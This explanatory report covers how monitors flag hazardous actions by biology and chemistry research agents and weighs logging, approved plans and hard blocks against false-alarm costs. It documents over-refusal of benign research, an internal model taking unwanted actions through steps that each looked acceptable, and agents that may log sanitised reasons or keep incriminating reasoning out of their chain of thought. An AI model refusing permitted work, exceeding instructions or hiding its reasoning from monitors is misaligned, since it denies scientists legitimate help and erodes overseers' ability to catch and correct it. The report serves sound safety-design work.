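# Graduated responses to flagged actions by biology and chemistry research agents

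## Research agents in biology and chemistry, and what happens when an action is flagged

A research agent is an AI system that pursues a scientific goal over many steps by using tools such as databases, computer code, ordering systems and laboratory equipment. In biology and chemistry, these agents now search the literature, design experiments, write instructions for laboratory robots and interpret the results. Some of these steps could cause harm, whether by accident or because someone intends it, so a second automated system, called a monitor, may check the agent's requests, reasoning, outputs or actions for hazards and flag anything suspicious. A flagged action may be dangerous, or it may be ordinary research that resembles something dangerous. A person or software has to decide whether to let the action proceed before anyone knows which it is.

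### The agent loop

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces machines that run their own experiments back two decades to the "Robot Scientist", which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them, interpreted the results and logged its reasoning in a form that people could audit. In newer agents, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, directs the work. The paper counts such a system as an autonomous research agent if it, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research.

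Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, describe how ChemCrow, a chemistry agent they first presented in 2023, works. They gave the language model GPT-4 a list of 18 tools with a description of each. The model writes a thought about where the task stands, names a tool and writes the input for it. Text generation then pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result as an "observation", which the model uses to write its next thought. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. One tool connected ChemCrow to a synthesis robot at IBM, which the agent used to make an insect repellent and three catalysts. When the robot's software found a procedure invalid, for example because it used too little solvent, the agent changed the procedure until it passed.

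*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent built around a GPT-4 "planner" with commands to search the web, run code, look up documentation and carry out experiments. In one demonstration, the researchers asked it to perform two well-known coupling reactions. The agent read about the reactions online, chose reagents from those on the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot, which moves small measured amounts of liquid between wells. The program used the wrong command name for the heating module, so the agent consulted the robot's documentation and corrected it. The program then ran, and chemical analysis showed both expected products. People moved the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

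By 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to make a protein more cheaply. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction compositions in two months and cut the cost by about 40 percent compared with a published benchmark. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) instead reports more than 30,000 experiments over six months. It adds that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that Ginkgo's founders still think people need to supply the questions and constraints.

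*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) also directly tested the step from text to physical work. Eight language models, each with coding tools and a simulator, had to write a script for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Software graded the scripts on details such as volumes, reagents and incubation. Two of the models earned full marks in all ten runs. Nine biologists with programming experience averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the coding format may have held the biologists back.

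They then tested an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, on a real robot with a commercial kit and the harmless test DNA that comes with it. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's deck and the position and concentration of each ingredient, then tried to run each script and pasted any error message back. Once a script compiled, the assistant made no more changes. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the right DNA. This shows that a language model's script can lead to a correct physical product, though three runs with a well-documented kit are a small sample, and a person stood by throughout.

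### One project from question to result

A project at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden shows what a harmless case can look like. According to *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* in The Brighter Side of News, the team assembled about 60,000 structured relationships on brewer's yeast, used software to search them for patterns, and arrived at 1,933 hypotheses about amino acids. A language model helped design the experiments and translated them into machine instructions. Robots grew the cells under different chemical stresses, while people set the boundaries and did some of the handling.

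Suppose a brewery's laboratory asks an agent which amino acids help yeast to survive in acid. The agent searches papers and databases and picks five candidates. It then designs an experiment, choosing the doses, the control wells without any supplement, the number of repeats and the plate layout. It orders the amino acids and the acid from a chemical supplier and, for a later round, a short piece of DNA that makes cells glow under stress. It writes a script for the robot and does a dry run, which executes the protocol only in software. The robot then fills the plate, incubates it and measures growth every hour. The agent fits curves to the measurements, concludes that two of the amino acids help, and either reports to the brewers or designs another experiment to answer a narrower question.

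*AutoLabs*, a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes much the same stages for a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. A monitor can be placed at any stage, and what it can still prevent depends on the stage.

| Stage of the yeast project | What a monitor can read | What stopping the agent still prevents |
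| --- | --- | --- |
| Request and literature search | The user's question, search terms, the agent's notes | All physical effects, and the spread of any finding that the user has not yet seen |
| Design | Compounds, doses, DNA sequences | The same |
| Ordering | Items, quantities, delivery address | Delivery, until the supplier ships; use, while the parcel stays closed |
| Robot script | The code and the dry run | All physical effects of the run |
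| Robotic execution | Each command, sensor readings, camera images | Later steps only; liquids stay mixed |
| Analysis and report | Data, conclusions, the text for the user | Release of the result |

The irreversible step is the point after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the harm. Where it falls depends on the harm. For a fire or a toxic vapour in the laboratory, everything up to the robot's first transfer is reversible, since the laboratory can delete a script and return a parcel. But if a user is seeking dangerous knowledge, the irreversible step may come on the first day, when the agent shows its design on a screen, and a monitor that watches only the robot would miss it.

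In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) single out DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard in biology, because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule that can propagate in a living system. The argument holds for projects that need new DNA, but much of chemistry and the first round of the yeast experiment do not require DNA synthesis.

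*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an error in a text decision can lead to an invalid calculation, an expensive simulation or a physical experiment, so a check at the text stage catches it before it reaches those stages. But an early monitor has little evidence. At the search stage, there is only an interest in yeast and acid to assess, not a protocol. The survey ranks agents by the outermost loop of action and feedback that they close without a person, from fixed workflows (level 1) through computation (level 2) and physical experiments (level 3) to the choice of a scientific agenda (level 4). From level 3 upwards, a monitor may be the only check between a measurement and the next physical step, because the agent can proceed without a person.

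Working systems already have checks at several of these points. In AutoLabs, the agent that the Pacific Northwest researchers built to turn a chemist's goal into robot instructions, the language model checks its own protocol against a checklist before the robot receives it. Software compares the protocol with the hardware's limits, a person reviews it before execution, and the system keeps a log, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. In the automated biology laboratory of *Words to World*, a benchmark from October 2026, the model chooses one operation at a time, and the surrounding software validates volumes, contamination limits and the order of devices before executing each operation.

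Most of these checks look for mistakes, so a hazardous protocol with correct volumes and clean pipette tips would pass the automated ones. The checks show where a hazard monitor could go and how finely it could divide the work, but not how well it would recognise a hazard.

### Three causes of a flag

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, sort the risks of scientific agents by source, mainly distinguishing users' malicious intent from the unintended consequences of benign tasks. A malicious user may ask for something dangerous outright or request innocent-looking parts one at a time. Piecemeal requests are harder to detect individually because the hazard appears only in the sequence.

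An agent can also reach a hazardous step without anyone intending it. While pursuing a user's legitimate goal, it may choose a reaction with a dangerous by-product or a condition unsuitable for the equipment. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to planning, because language models are good at immediate tasks but poor at weighing a plan's long-term risks. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 made a harmless choice that nobody had requested. When the team gave it access to new reagents, it put as many of them into the mixture as it could, Scientific American reported. The same tendency with more reactive ingredients would deserve a flag.

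Ordinary work can also resemble either of these. Chan and colleagues note that biological research and weapons development often need the same materials and technology, which makes misuse hard to tell from innovation. Work that could serve either purpose is called dual-use, but other work can be flagged too. The brewers' experiment tests which doses kill cells and which treatments make the survivors tougher, and it involves ordering acid. A monitor that reads those phrases without the context could well flag it. A flag on an action that is legitimate and safe enough to proceed is a false positive.

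What counts as a good response to a flagged action depends on what caused the flag. If the agent has drifted, the laboratory can usually change one step and keep the project. If the user is malicious, explaining what was wrong with the step may contribute to the harm. If the flag is a false positive, waiting delays the work for no benefit. Monitors typically detect the action but not the cause, so designers must choose a response that is tolerable in all three cases.

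### Why a safe chat model does not settle the matter

AI companies train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests. An agent combines a language model with a harness, the instructions and software that connect the model to its tools and pass results back. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested whether a model's training to refuse such requests carries over to agents built on it. They took five science harnesses and four models, put the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model alone and to each agent, and compared how often the answers gave real help.

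Some agents helped much more often than their underlying models did, even on plain requests. Others behaved about the same as their models, or more safely. With the latest of the four models, the difference nearly disappeared on plain requests but returned when the researchers used adversarial versions. No simple rule predicted an agent's behavior from its model alone.

Lee and colleagues do not know which part of a harness causes the change. The model receives a request under different instructions, surrounded by other material, and spread over several calls, and any of these may make it look less like the kind of request the model learned to refuse. The study covers only chemistry, used language models to judge the answers, and tested agents that answered in text and did not control a robot. It is good evidence that a company must test the composed agent, and test it again whenever the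 model, the instructions or the tools change. It is much weaker evidence of how often a laboratory agent in daily use would do something dangerous.

There is a similar gap in competence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 study of agents that operate atomic-force microscopes, in which good scores on questions about the field did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory. Even if a model's refusals were just as reliable inside an agent harness, they would not solve the problem of the drifting agent, because in that case the user never makes a request that should be refused. The hazard arises in the agent's plan or in the laboratory work, so the checks have to be made there.

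### The hard block and five other responses

A hard block refuses the flagged action and offers no route to continue. ChemCrow had an early hard block that stopped execution with a warning if the agent's safety tools found that a molecule was a controlled chemical. Bran and colleagues state the general rule: "If the proposed reaction is deemed dangerous, execution stops."

Blocking is hard to improve on when an action really is hazardous, provided the block comes before the irreversible step. Its weakness is false positives, and the harm they do depends on how accurate the monitor is and how rare real hazards are. An agent that revises a procedure until the robot accepts it, as ChemCrow did over the solvent, may also treat a refusal as one more error to fix, so the block has to cover the agent's aim as well as the particular wording or step. A block in the middle of a run also leaves materials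 behind, such as live cells or a half-filled plate. In *Words to World*, the model must leave the pipette in a safe, clean state before it ends an experiment, and a block that froze the robot would skip that step.

A graduated response is anything between ignoring the flag and a hard block. If the monitor flags the yeast agent's order for acid, or the protocol that uses it, the laboratory could log the flag and let the agent continue, leaving a record for a person to examine later. It could first run the protocol in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) or in a simulation such as a digital twin (a software copy of the laboratory). It could hand the flagged step to a fallback model, which is less capable and so would add less to a dangerous project. It could require an approved plan, a written set of steps and limits that a person has accepted and that the agent must stay within.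 Or it could place a hold on the action, pausing it for a set or bounded time, after which someone releases, changes or cancels it.

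## Measuring the cost of false alarms against the risk that remains

The choice among these responses depends on how often the monitor is wrong, how much a false alarm sets back the research, and how much harm each response fails to prevent when the flag is right. The best measurements are of chat models that refuse requests. There is less data on agents, and a laboratory still has to assume some of the numbers it needs most.

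### How well safeguards sort requests

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built the test from 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public and should always answer the other 144, which concern benign biology. Each model receives each prompt ten times, without tools or earlier conversation. A response counts as a refusal if the provider's filter blocks it or if at least two of three language models judge that it lacks the requested content, so a vague answer is a refusal but a full answer with a warning is not.

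SecureBio ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the prompts it should have refused and allowed 95.3 percent of the benign ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent and allowed 99 percent. Astra therefore missed about half as many risky prompts as Sol, but wrongly refused nearly five times as many benign ones.

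OpenAI's own biology test covers the model's answers alone, without the separate monitors that sit around it. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Prompts | What the score counts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | Safe responses | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe responses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | Requests not refused without need | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

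Scores on OpenAI's test change in the same direction from Sol to Astra as they do in BioTIER, but they are much better. The two tests use different prompts, and OpenAI grades against its own policy, under which a response can be safe even if it isn't a refusal. Some of the 17.1 percent that Astra let through in BioTIER may also be harmless, since SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that non-refusals vary considerably in risk.

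Neither test gives the false-positive rate that a particular laboratory would see. Ten of BioTIER's 24 benign themes, such as virology and biosafety, are deliberately close to dangerous topics, and the most cautious models' wrongful refusals were concentrated in those ten. A brewery that asks about yeast would probably see fewer than 4.7 false refusals in 100, and a virology group would probably see more. The rate also depends on who is asking. Of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse, 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified researchers, so in a vetted laboratory more than a third of the "correct" refusals would become false positives.

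The 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of the risky prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share, but it also answered the smallest share of benign prompts, 76.3 percent. The same tension appears outside biology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, averaged over all categories of harm, the company's open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

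A refusal rate alone is a poor measure of judgment, because a model that refuses everything scores 100 percent. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on prompts that keep the task fixed and vary only the biological target and its regulatory risk class, uses Youden's J instead. J is the share of hazardous cases flagged minus the share of benign cases flagged, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. Calculated from the BioTIER figures, J is 0.78 for Astra, 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

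These error rates can change quickly. Marshall and colleagues re-ran four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky prompts had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, those of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had fallen by 15 and 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.8's had barely changed. All four answered benign prompts about as often as before, which makes Gemini's increase encouraging. But a laboratory that sets its responses by one month's error rates may be relying on outdated ones the next.

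### What changes when the safeguard watches an agent

BioTIER measures refusals of requests, not flags on an agent's actions, and a monitor that reads a robot script or a data file has different evidence. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of a research agent. It tests agents on 61 routine analyses from published papers and 46 fictional jobs that look ordinary but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file that the agent must analyse before the danger becomes apparent. The researchers ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times on every task.

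Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine work more often than the hazardous work. For those combinations, J is negative, and a refusal is weak evidence that the task is harmless.

The test's design partly explains this. The routine tasks used many alarming words, and the specialists who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided them, which makes the test about as hard as possible for a filter that reacts to words. Real hazards will sometimes be easier to spot. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a cautious provider could defend refusing some of them. Still, the combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the safeguards were responding to surface text in both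 sets.

Newer systems may do better. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50 percent on both halves of the test. This is a developer's claim about its own model, and 50 percent is a modest threshold.

Some tools already treat flagging an action and blocking it as separate decisions. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen for agents that design changes to genomes and reports the two outcomes separately. The screen wrongly flagged about 41 (6.8 percent) of 605 genes that no source associates with a hazard. It also flagged all 120 genes in a group that warrants a flag but not a refusal, and refused none of them. It refused none of another 288 legitimate research items, although with a sample of that size the true refusal rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The developers ran these tests themselves on their own control sets, but the results show why a false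 flag need not stop an experiment.

The evidence on laboratory accidents, as opposed to misuse, comes from *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers filmed workbenches, fume hoods and sinks through a robot's cameras and devised 164 tasks in four tiers of danger, with a required response for each tier. The robot may carry out a harmless task alone. It must make a check or correction when the risk is low, stop and alert a person when the hazard is moderate, and refuse when the task involves a serious violation.

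More than 30 models then answered questions about the scenes. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 76.4 percent and people scored 92.0. When the models had to name the hazards and write a plan, GPT-5.2's overall safety score was 53.7, compared with 87.3 for people. Scores dropped by an average of 32 percent between the two formats. On the two more dangerous tiers, accuracy was 67.1 percent for GPT-5.2, 77.1 for Gemini-3-Pro and 94.5 for people. All of these models predate GPT-6 Astra, and no robot acted on the answers. The models were also judging their own tasks, which differs from a separate monitor's job. Still, choosing among graduated responses requires judging severity, and these models were much worse at that than people.

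### Rare hazards make most flags wrong

Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that 1 action in 1,000 is hazardous. Suppose also that BioTIER's rates for Astra held for an agent's actions. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 would be hazardous and 99,900 benign. The monitor would flag about 83 of the hazardous actions (82.9 percent) and about 4,695 of the benign ones (4.7 percent). Only 83 of the 4,778 flags, or roughly 1.7 percent, would be correct.

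The base rate, which is the share of all actions that are hazardous, affects this result more than the quality of the monitor does. *LabGuard* (2026), which turns written laboratory rules into automatic checks on a robot's actions, uses a test set of 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. On such a set, nearly 98 percent of the flags from a monitor with Astra's error rates would be correct. The increase from 1.7 percent would come entirely from the higher share of hazards. Developers have good reason to fill a test with hazards, since a test with a realistic share of them would have to be enormous, but the precision they measure does not carry over to daily use.

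The same arithmetic for three sets of BioTIER rates, again per 100,000 actions with 100 hazards among them:

| Model whose rates the monitor has | Hazards flagged | Hazards missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Chance of a false flag in 50 benign steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | 34 | 999 | 6.2% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 | 17 | 4,695 | 1.7% | 91% |
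| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 4 | 23,676 | 0.4% | Over 99.9% |

Sol scores worst of the three on Youden's J, but its flags are by far the most likely to be correct. J gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but benign actions here outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, and each extra percentage point of false positives adds another thousand flags. Sol also misses twice as many hazards as Astra, so its more reliable flags do not make it the better safeguard. Which of them a laboratory should prefer depends on how it responds to flags. A laboratory that blocks every flagged action may find Astra's 4,695 false flags intolerable, while one that only logs most of them may accept that number to catch 17 more hazards.

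The last column of the table applies only to agents. A chat user who gets a false refusal can rephrase the question, but an agent may take dozens of steps towards one goal, and a wrong block at any step can end the project. At a false-flag rate of 4.7 percent per step, the chance that 50 benign steps all pass is 0.953^50, or about 9 percent, so about 91 percent of harmless runs of that length would have at least one false flag.

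That calculation wrongly treats the steps as independent. A word that sets off the monitor in step 3 will probably still be in the agent's notes in step 30, and some kinds of step are more likely to be flagged than others. When Liu and colleagues ran ABC-Bench, three Claude models each refused more than half of the attempts at a DNA-design task, but hardly any model refused to write the robot script. Such clustering leaves the average at 2.35 false flags per run but concentrates them in fewer runs, so more runs finish without a flag while others stop repeatedly. The repeated stops would fall on laboratories that do sensitive but legitimate work.

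For software agents, there is at least one false-alarm rate for whole runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which formal monitors, which check a recorded run against fixed rules, caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of benign runs. That rate is far below 91 percent but still high.

Better monitors would help. At this base rate, a monitor that catches 82.9 percent of hazards could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,200 benign actions if half of its flags are to be right. OpenAI already checks in two stages, with a fast classifier that picks out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model that then decides whether to block the response. Anthropic has reported an 85 percent cut in its biology fallbacks. A cut of that size in Astra's false flags, with no loss of true ones, would raise the share of correct flags sixfold, but only to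 about 10 percent.

### Putting a price on each response

A flag that is right 1.7 percent of the time can still justify a drastic response if the hazard is bad enough. The expected cost of a response *r* to one flagged action makes the comparison explicit:

C = k + (1 − p)d + p·s·L

Here *p* is the probability that the flag is right, and *k* is the burden of handling the flag, which arises whether or not there was a hazard. A benign action loses *d* under the response, through delay, worse results or abandonment. A hazardous action would cause a loss *L* with no response at all, and *s* is the share of that loss that remains after the response. The false-positive burden, meaning everything lost or spent because of false positives, is (1 − p)d plus most of k. The residual risk, meaning the expected harm that remains after the response, is p·s·L.

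This calculation uses the *p* of 0.0173 from the Astra example and counts everything in hours of a scientist's work. The values of *k*, *d* and *s* below are invented. A log entry takes three minutes and stops almost nothing. An approved plan takes an hour of review and sets a benign project back four hours. A block needs no handling but destroys 20 hours of legitimate work.

| Response | k | d | s | C at L = 100 | C at L = 1,000 | C at L = 100,000 |
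| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log and continue | 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 | **1.6** | 15.6 | 1,557 |
| Approved plan | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 5.1 | **6.7** | 178 |
| Hard block | 0 | 20 | 0.02 | 19.7 | 20.0 | **54** |

Logging loses the least time overall when the possible loss, *L*, is 100 hours, the plan when it is 1,000 and the block when it is 100,000. The plan overtakes logging at about 353 hours, and the block overtakes the plan at about 10,600. Because the plan is best over a thirtyfold range, a laboratory needs only a fair idea of which range *L* falls in.

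The points at which the response changes depend on the base rate of hazardous actions. If 1 action in 100 were hazardous instead of 1 in 1,000, about 15 percent of flags would be correct, and the switch from logging to the plan would come at 36 hours and the switch from the plan to the block at about 1,040 hours. An agent working for anonymous customers and one working for a known team could therefore warrant different responses to the same flagged action, even with the same monitor.

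If the laboratory blocked every flagged action, it would lose about 1,130 hours of legitimate work for each real hazard it stopped, because there are 4,695 false flags and 83 true ones.

The weakest input is *s*, because it depends on the cause and timing of the flag as well as the response. After the irreversible step, *s* is close to 1 whatever the response. Before it, blocking a robot command may well stop 98 percent of the harm, but blocking a request for information stops much less if the user can ask elsewhere. In BioTIER, the least restrictive model answered 379 of the 398 prompts it should have refused. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security while capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. That argument applies to knowledge but is weaker for actions,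 because running a model on a personal computer does not give the user access to a robotic laboratory.

A response can reduce harm only from actions that the monitor flags. At Astra's rates, 17.1 percent of the total harm never raises a flag. When the harm that gets past each response is added, about 19 percent of the original harm would remain in a laboratory that blocks every flagged action, and about 25 percent in one that requires a plan each time. Among flagged actions, blocking leaves a fifth as much harm as requiring a plan. The difference is much smaller over the whole system, and money spent on a better monitor might improve safety more than a harsher response would.

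### What hard stops have cost so far

Existing data can help estimate the value of *d* for a block. In the BioSecBench-Refusal runs, OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40 percent of the routine tasks before the model reasoned about them, and the model itself declined only another 4 percent. Each of those tasks came from published research, so the filter was stricter than the journals that published the work. Wintermute and colleagues counted refusals but did not track whether a biologist would then rephrase the request, switch models or give up, so the 40 percent figure measures how often the filter interrupted work, not how much research was lost.

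OpenAI's system card provides another rough measure of how often a model refuses. To avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, the company scores some tests twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer. The gap between the scores is roughly the share of questions the model refused. On questions about errors in commonly published laboratory protocols, Astra's score rises from 41.4 to 45.4 percent. On a second test, which scientists wrote from procedures they had used themselves in fields such as genetics and virology, it rises from 48.4 to 63.5 percent, so Astra refused about 15 percent of those troubleshooting questions. Some of these refusals are presumably deliberate, because OpenAI regards troubleshooting as one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to cause harm, but they also deny help to honest scientists whose experiments have failed.

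Other models have refused much more. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 declined to answer between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in two expert sets on pathogens and molecular biology. On the questions they answered, both did better than their rivals, which refused less often.

Testimony from working scientists is scarcer. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Boyle helped to create the benchmark, so he is not a neutral source. In a later post, LatchBio says that models with stricter safeguards often refuse benign work such as designing personalised cancer vaccines.

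None of this evidence comes from an experiment that assigned some people to a hard stop and others to normal practice, but there is one from medicine. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, randomised 1,981 clinicians. One group's ordering software all but prevented them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect, and the other group worked as usual. Clinicians gave up the flagged order after 57 percent of alerts, compared with about 14 percent in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients.

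Those percentages don't apply to research agents, because the alert covered a single, well-understood pair of drugs and stopped professionals who had a patient waiting. The reason for ending the trial is still relevant, because blocking an agent can also cause the kind of harm the block is meant to prevent. In that case, *d* can no longer be measured in lost hours. An agent running a diagnostic assay for a hospital, or controlling a reaction that needs cooling, is in a similar position to the clinician.

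### When the loss is unknown or catastrophic

Most laboratories can estimate the loss from a ruined batch or a small fire because these happen often enough. They have no comparable record for a release that starts an epidemic, and the formula fails in several ways for such a release.

A single policy for all flags depends on their average loss, which the laboratory cannot estimate reliably. Suppose that 99 flags in 100 concern a possible loss of 100 hours and the remaining one a loss of a million. The average is about 10,100 hours, at which the plan narrowly beats the block. If two flags in 100 are catastrophic instead, the block has the lowest expected loss for every flag. In both cases, logging would have been the right response to at least 98 of the 100. The laboratory cannot tell one in 100 from two in 100 without a history of catastrophes to count.

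With a very large *L*, lost research time also stops affecting the comparison. At a million hours, a difference of 0.01 in *s* amounts to 173 hours per flag, more than eight times what a block destroys. The ranking then depends only on which response lets through the smallest share of harm, and *s* is the quantity least supported by measurement. Deciding by the worst case instead of the average has the same effect.

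With a large enough *L*, the same reasoning would also justify switching the agent off. About 1 in 5,600 of the actions that Astra's rates would leave unflagged is hazardous. Once *L* passes roughly 114,000 hours, blocking those actions too, and therefore every action, has a lower expected loss than letting them proceed. If *L* is infinite, every response that lets anything through has an infinite expected loss, so the formula cannot rank those responses. Some people would accept switching the agent off for certain kinds of work, but as a general rule this would end automated research in biology because of a made-up value of *L*.

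It is also unclear whether *L* should be assigned to a single action. OpenAI writes that it worries less about one response slipping past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, a laboratory that assesses each flagged step separately will see only small losses, log each step and let it proceed, even though the loss from the whole sequence is enormous. This objection is weaker for accidents, since one bad instruction to a robot can be enough to cause one.

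A more workable approach is to sort flags by their worst plausible outcome, as LABSHIELD's four tiers do, before weighing false alarms against the remaining risk. The formula would then apply only in tiers where the loss has a believable upper limit. For the top tier, a laboratory can set a ceiling on the residual risk it will accept, or prohibit the action outright, and leave *d* out of the decision. Sorting also introduces errors, and LABSHIELD's results suggest that models should not yet do it unaided. But a person can decide in advance that an order for yeast supplements belongs in a low tier, and a false flag on that order then takes up three minutes instead of 20 hours.

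## Logging the action and letting it continue

Logging is the lightest response to a flag because the agent never has to stop. If a monitor flags the yeast agent's order for acid, the order still goes to the supplier, and a reviewer (a person or a second model) can cancel it until it ships. Honest researchers lose almost nothing, but logging makes them safer only if a reviewer finds the hazard in the record in time to stop it.

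### What goes into the record

A minimal log has one line for each action. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant with such a log. Each line gives the tool and its inputs, the time, the run, the model in use and the files the action read or wrote. It also gives a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change. The software adds lines but never alters old ones. A reviewer could tell from a log like this that the yeast agent ordered acid, but not whether the parcel has arrived or what the robot has done with it.

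A laboratory therefore also needs records from outside the software. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) points out that measurements in an automated laboratory arrive late, and that the evidence includes sample identifiers, instrument files and operators' approvals. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a ledger that links these records. Each entry is one event, such as an observation, a proposal from the agent, a safety check's decision, a command to a device or the device's reply, and it links to the event that caused it. The ledger records these links explicitly because instruments' clocks drift, and the order in which messages arrive does not prove which event caused which. A reviewer can use the links to tell a bad proposal from a sound command that a device failed to carry out. The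 ledger is still mostly a design, and its hardware and safety tests are not complete.

Ordinary laboratory records leave out the agent's reasoning. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that kept it. Agents ran experiments on nanoparticle films at a synchrotron, an accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, for more than 50 hours under one scientist's direction. The team saved every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents. Language models then traced who had proposed, approved or corrected each step, and a link counted only if two of three model verifiers agreed on it. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's input, so a single agent's log would often have been incomplete. The audit did not look for hazards, but a hazard reviewer would need the same record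 of where decisions came from.

Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may log a sanitised rationale while acting for other reasons, and that a step outside the recorded system, such as a manual edit, leaves no trace. The first problem especially affects logs that the agent writes about itself. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recommends such logs, alongside automatic traces, partly because they help an agent keep its place in a long project. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Reviewers should trust tool calls and instrument readings more than the agent's account of them.

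### OpenAI's asynchronous monitor

OpenAI already runs a monitor of this kind on Astra's work for customers. It reads the conversation's inputs and outputs and the agent's chain of thought and actions, and checks for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. The monitor is asynchronous, so the agent does not wait for it. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, review the agent's actions and decide whether to resume, with the monitor still running. If the monitor stops a conversation in the API, the interface that other companies' programs use, that conversation cannot resume.

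The approach came out of problems with an internal OpenAI model built to work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access after the model took unwanted actions, some of them through steps that looked acceptable individually. OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent has done in a run, and replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the safeguards on the incidents that had prompted them, and it gives no detection rate.

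Logging a flagged action avoids disruption only if the flag triggers nothing further, because a monitor that can also pause tasks still interrupts work over false alarms. According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Astra*, OpenAI expects its new safeguards to slow, pause or end some entirely harmless tasks, including ones an agent has been running for a while, and concedes that they create more friction at launch than it wants.

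Some programs send the API stateless requests, which carry no lasting identifier linking them to earlier requests. The monitor still reads each request and can alert the customer, but it cannot combine them into one trajectory or pause the conversation. A laboratory that builds an agent this way would have to keep a linked record of the requests and act on the alerts itself.

The monitor is also aimed at agents that depart from their instructions, which excludes an agent that faithfully carries out a malicious user's plan. OpenAI has separate monitors for misuse. Some of them pause the output while a second check runs, and OpenAI can restrict an account after repeated attempts at misuse.

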